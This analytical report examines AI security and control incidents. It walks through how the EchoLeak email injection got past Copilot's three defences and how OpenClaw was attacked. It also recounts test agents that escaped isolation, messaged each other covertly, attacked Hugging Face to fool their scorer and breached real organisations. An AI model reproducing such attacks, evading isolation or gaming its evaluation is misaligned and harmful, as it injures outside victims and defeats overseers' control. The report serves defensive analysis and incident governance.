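In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Like the email assistant, Copilot reads an employee's mail and files and answers questions about them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material. The email contained instructions worded as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about company business, it retrieved the email together with internal documents and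 put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Security people call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a rule stopped the program from loading images from unapproved sites. The researchers got past all three. The image rule failed because the approved sites included one of Microsoft's own services, which would fetch outside addresses on request.

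Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, published an advisory on 11 June and said it knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, although both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim.

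Only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. On MITRE's scale it would count as Demonstrated rather than Realized. They also write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical, although Zenity's researchers had already attacked the same product, Copilot, by email in August 2024 and planted false bank details in its answers.

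This failure occurred even though the threat was known and the frameworks had relevant controls. Academic researchers had demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, and OWASP's 2025 list ranked prompt injection first. Reddy and Gujral match steps of the attack to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 on least privilege, information flow and boundary protection.

The gap was most plausibly in testing the finished product. Each defence stopped the obvious form of the attack but failed against a variation, which an adaptive tester would look for. Microsoft had an experienced AI red team, so it didn't lack the skill. The public record doesn't show whether that team ever attacked these three defences together, or whether someone had reported the weakness and a manager had accepted it. If a manager had accepted it, the gap would be in governance.

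Reddy and Gujral first suggest marking outside text so that the model treats it as data. They write that this separation could have blocked EchoLeak, but their table of defences lists it as failing to stop the final theft. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also beat Spotlighting, a defence of this type. In the table, Reddy and Gujral favour human approval and limits on which addresses the program may contact. Their assessment is theoretical because they ran no experiments, but it matches David C's advice to rely on safeguards outside the model.

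This case should worry the email company, because its approval rule holds back messages and EchoLeak didn't send one. The limit in the risk register also mentions only messages, so a contract could leave the company inside an image address without breaking the limit. The builders did plan, under the tenth entry on OWASP's list, to check whether images load automatically. If images do load automatically, the committee should reword the limit to cover any route out of the company.

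A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when users had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the stolen data left from the AI provider's servers, so the customer's own logs might have shown no trace of the theft. Customers cannot close that monitoring gap alone and have to ask the provider for logs.

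### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE investigated in early 2026, had less protection to get past. Besides the web page that planted lasting instructions in the agent, MITRE's four cases included three different kinds of failure:

- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. Through them, the researcher could read passwords for connected services and take over the agent.
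- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated a malicious "skill", an add-on that users download from a shared registry. It recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researchers had also exploited flaws in the registry, so the count may not reflect real users.
- On 1 February, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer, partly by switching off the agent's requests for confirmation.

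MITRE attributes much of the danger to the agent's design. Skills ran with all the agent's privileges. The agent stored text from websites in the same memory as its user's commands, without recording which to trust, and it could delete files or send data out without approval.

MITRE's table lists 14 techniques without marking which seven are new. Some are established, such as prompt injection. Others require an agent to attack, such as stealing credentials from the agent's configuration, poisoning its memory, changing its settings and destroying data through its tools. MITRE describes the seven as unique to OpenClaw, but also writes that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. These statements are consistent only if "new" means new to the catalogue.

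Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Four cases are weak evidence for this claim. Researchers produced all four within ten days, so the most frequent techniques may be the ones researchers like to try. MITRE also uses a technique's maturity grade to estimate its likelihood, but the grade doesn't measure likelihood.

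MITRE responded quickly in its ATLAS catalogue, publishing 15 days after the first case. The OpenClaw project's volunteers also drafted a threat model, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent and its skill registry. But the danger of leaving a control panel full of passwords open to the internet was clear without a new ATLAS entry.

MITRE counted the exposed panels but did not report who owned them, so its figures don't show how many were "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff install without approval. Shadow AI is a plausible explanation, because anyone can install a free agent without a purchase order that would alert the security team. But some of the panels may have belonged to hobbyists, and others to companies that had approved the agent and configured it badly.

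Approval would also have made little difference in some cases. The malicious link exploited a software flaw that an approved copy would have had too. A company could still have reduced the damage by running OpenClaw on a separate machine with few passwords, but only if someone there knew about the agent. The most likely gap is therefore in governance for the exposed panels, starting with the inventory, and in engineering for the other three cases, because the project gave the agent wide powers and few boundaries.

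### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of hacking ability in which the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and pooled what they found. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents in contact with one another, 700 of which took part in the attack.

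| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
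| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

Several safeguards were missing or failed. The isolation depended on a shared server that could reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had left out the classifiers that block risky requests in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Its monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the test. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

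General warnings were available to OpenAI. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had defined loss-of-control incidents as cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, and had called for emergency plans. AI researchers had also known for at least a decade that models find unintended ways to score well on tests. Standard incident guidance was less helpful. Nelson's talk on 14 May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), listed roles AI can have in an incident, such as the victim of an attack or a tool for deceiving people. Japan AISI considers existing response frameworks inadequate for abnormal AI behaviour that operators can't control.

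IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) locates the gaps in monitoring and governance. The May observation supports this, because OpenAI had the evidence but restarted the tests before the right people understood it. Engineering also failed, because the isolation didn't hold. OpenAI also blames the models' training, which had rewarded some kinds of cheating. That is a problem of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), which lies outside all three layers.

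In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find the breaches. That is about one case in 47,000 runs, so a small sample would almost certainly have missed them. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. One model had published a malicious software package, which computers outside the test then downloaded and ran.

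TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The missing safeguard was a check that the machines were offline. Agreeing on a perfect list of permitted targets would not have prevented this problem.

OpenAI had a similar case with the testing company Irregular, in which a fictional target's name matched a real website. Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to one fault in one test scenario, so counting disclosures can overstate the number of separate mistakes.

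The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the three changes the institute made before resuming most of its tests: tighter internet controls, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments.

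| Test | How agents reached the internet | Most plausible gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | They got around the isolation | Engineering, monitoring and governance |
| Anthropic's tests with a partner | Somebody had left the connection open | Test preparation and supplier terms |
| AISI's test | The testers allowed it | Test design and monitoring |

A stronger isolation system might have helped OpenAI, but it would not have helped AISI, which had opened the connection itself.

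Nobody knows how many such cases there were. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece, counts roughly 30 disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and estimates a true total above 80. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands are possible. These estimates differ so much partly because nobody can count an incident until someone notices it.

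### The definition of an SI control incident

NIST, the NSA and CISA named these events "SI control incidents" on 16 October 2026. The term applies when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The limits can be implicit, so the operator need not have told the agents not to break into other companies. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

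NIST's older glossary entry for *security incident* covers events that endanger a system or its information, or that violate security policies. According to National Law Review, a cybersecurity incident targets someone's system, while a control incident originates from the AI system. One event can be both, as in July, when OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had an ordinary break-in. A control incident can also involve no hacking at all, for instance if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery.

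"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the term excludes EchoLeak and the hijacking of OpenClaw by a hidden instruction. OpenAI's agents fit the definition well, since nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Some followed requests from other agents, but those agents were neither the operator nor an adversary.

Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. If a model is told to attack a simulated target and attacks a real one because the simulation is connected to the internet, it has arguably done what its operator asked. But the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. The victim needs the same help either way. To classify the incident, investigators would have to read the model's instructions and records to see whether it had signs that the target was real.

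### Why catalogues of attackers fit these cases poorly

MITRE built ATLAS around an adversary who takes steps to reach goals. Some of the steps in the Hugging Face attack would fit that scheme, since using someone else's credentials is the same act whether a person or an agent does it. So defenders can still use the catalogues to recognise an intrusion. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems without having to know what had started it.

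The problem arises earlier, when a team uses a catalogue to decide which threats to consider. The email assistant's builders filtered ATLAS for three attackers: a stranger, a dishonest employee and an intruder with a stolen password. An OpenAI team using the same method would have had no reason to count its own test agents as attackers, so it could have reasonably removed the relevant techniques and been unprepared for them.

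Threat intelligence has the same limitation, because there was no criminal group to follow. The motive was also unusual for a crime. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing. An analyst who asked who would profit from the attack would not have predicted it.

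Lists of weaknesses cover such cases better because some entries, such as OWASP's Excessive Agency, apply even when nobody has bad intentions. A team can also adapt the filtering method by adding the AI system itself as a fourth "attacker" and asking what it could do with its own access while pursuing its task badly. The email assistant, for example, might send a confidential contract to a customer because that was the quickest way to answer a question. The approval rule would hold back this message too, because the rule applies regardless of why the assistant wrote it.

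### Which of the ten practices are governance and which are testing

The agencies published ten practices along with their definitions. The Vanguard USA reports that they are aimed particularly at work on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The practices don't use the three layers, and several cover more than one kind of work:

| Practice | Main kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Engineering, with some testing | Attack the controls before relying on them |
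| 2. Organisational readiness | Governance | Assess the risk and get senior approval before a run |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Monitoring | Plant "canaries", traps that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Testing | Try to deceive or disable them |
| 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Incident response | Have people verify the key facts |
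| 6. Limiting damage and shutting down | Incident response, under a policy set in advance | Pause similar agents as well |
| 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Testing, then governance | Replay the incident, then record who accepts the remaining risk |
| 8. Working with affected parties | Governance | Notify victims that were not the final target |
| 9. Notifying government | Governance | Make the legally required reports, then share near-misses voluntarily |
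| 10. Informing the public | Governance | Publish details early where appropriate |

None of the ten is mainly about threat knowledge, although the reports in practices 9 and 10 could eventually give catalogues something to record.

In Practice 4, the agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, because people can't read so much data. The agencies also advise testing controls with AI systems as well as people, provided that an AI tester that strays outside its task can't harm critical systems.

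Practice 7 would have mattered most in early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped out the agents' messages, and resumed testing. Staff would first have had to show that the new controls would have caught the earlier activity, which would have required finding out what that activity was. A successful replay of earlier activity still proves little about new routes, and the agents found some after the rebuild.

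The practices also call for independent outside auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood, instead of established security firms. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, however, which is a large security company. A review's scope matters as much as who conducts it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review, however thorough, could not explain why nobody acted on the warning in May.

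The TechRadar article objects that the practices neglect the victims, who mostly weren't training or testing agents. Some waited a long time for news, as when Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Practice 8 requires developers to notify victims, so the objection is partly about who the document addresses. A better objection is that the monitoring practice lists the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts. A company that uses agents should monitor those accounts and keys itself.

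These practices are voluntary, but a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. ExecutiveGov reports that later phases of the agencies' work may cover agentic AI further.

### The limits of diagnosis in hindsight

It is easy to show that the ten practices would have helped OpenAI, because the agencies wrote them after a summer of such incidents. Reddy and Gujral's table matching EchoLeak to NIST's controls also benefits from hindsight. A matching control, like a matching catalogue entry, is easy to find after an attack, but a security team preparing beforehand has to choose from hundreds of controls without knowing what the attack will be.

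On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. By 26 August, its investigators and METR had found that most of the agents already had the answers and were trying to satisfy the scorer. A developer that acted on the first account might have hidden its answer keys better without addressing the agents' actual motive.

Later measurements can also make a problem look more visible than it was. OpenAI reports that cheating and forbidden messages became more common during the training of a model that contributed to the incident. But it measured this with monitors it had improved using lessons from the investigation, so although the figures are good evidence about the model, they are poor evidence of what staff could have seen in June. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have prompted a faster response. To judge how serious that failure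 was, an outsider would need to know how many similar signals turned out to be false alarms.

When several layers fail together, singling out one as the gap is partly arbitrary. Better isolation, a working alert, a message from one team to another or a stricter rule for restarting might each have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. An engineer will tend to blame the isolation and a manager the missed message, and both can be right. The company has to fix more than one weakness because it can't know which will matter next time.

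A reviewer can reduce the bias by looking for evidence dated before the failure. OpenAI's team saw forbidden internet access in late May, so that gap was visible at the time. Zenity's attack on Copilot gave Microsoft reason to expect malicious emails, but it didn't reveal the hole in the rule about images. Anthropic or its partner could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from a test machine. Nobody at OpenAI could have listed the flaw in the shared server before the agents found it, but OpenAI had given that server its internet access.
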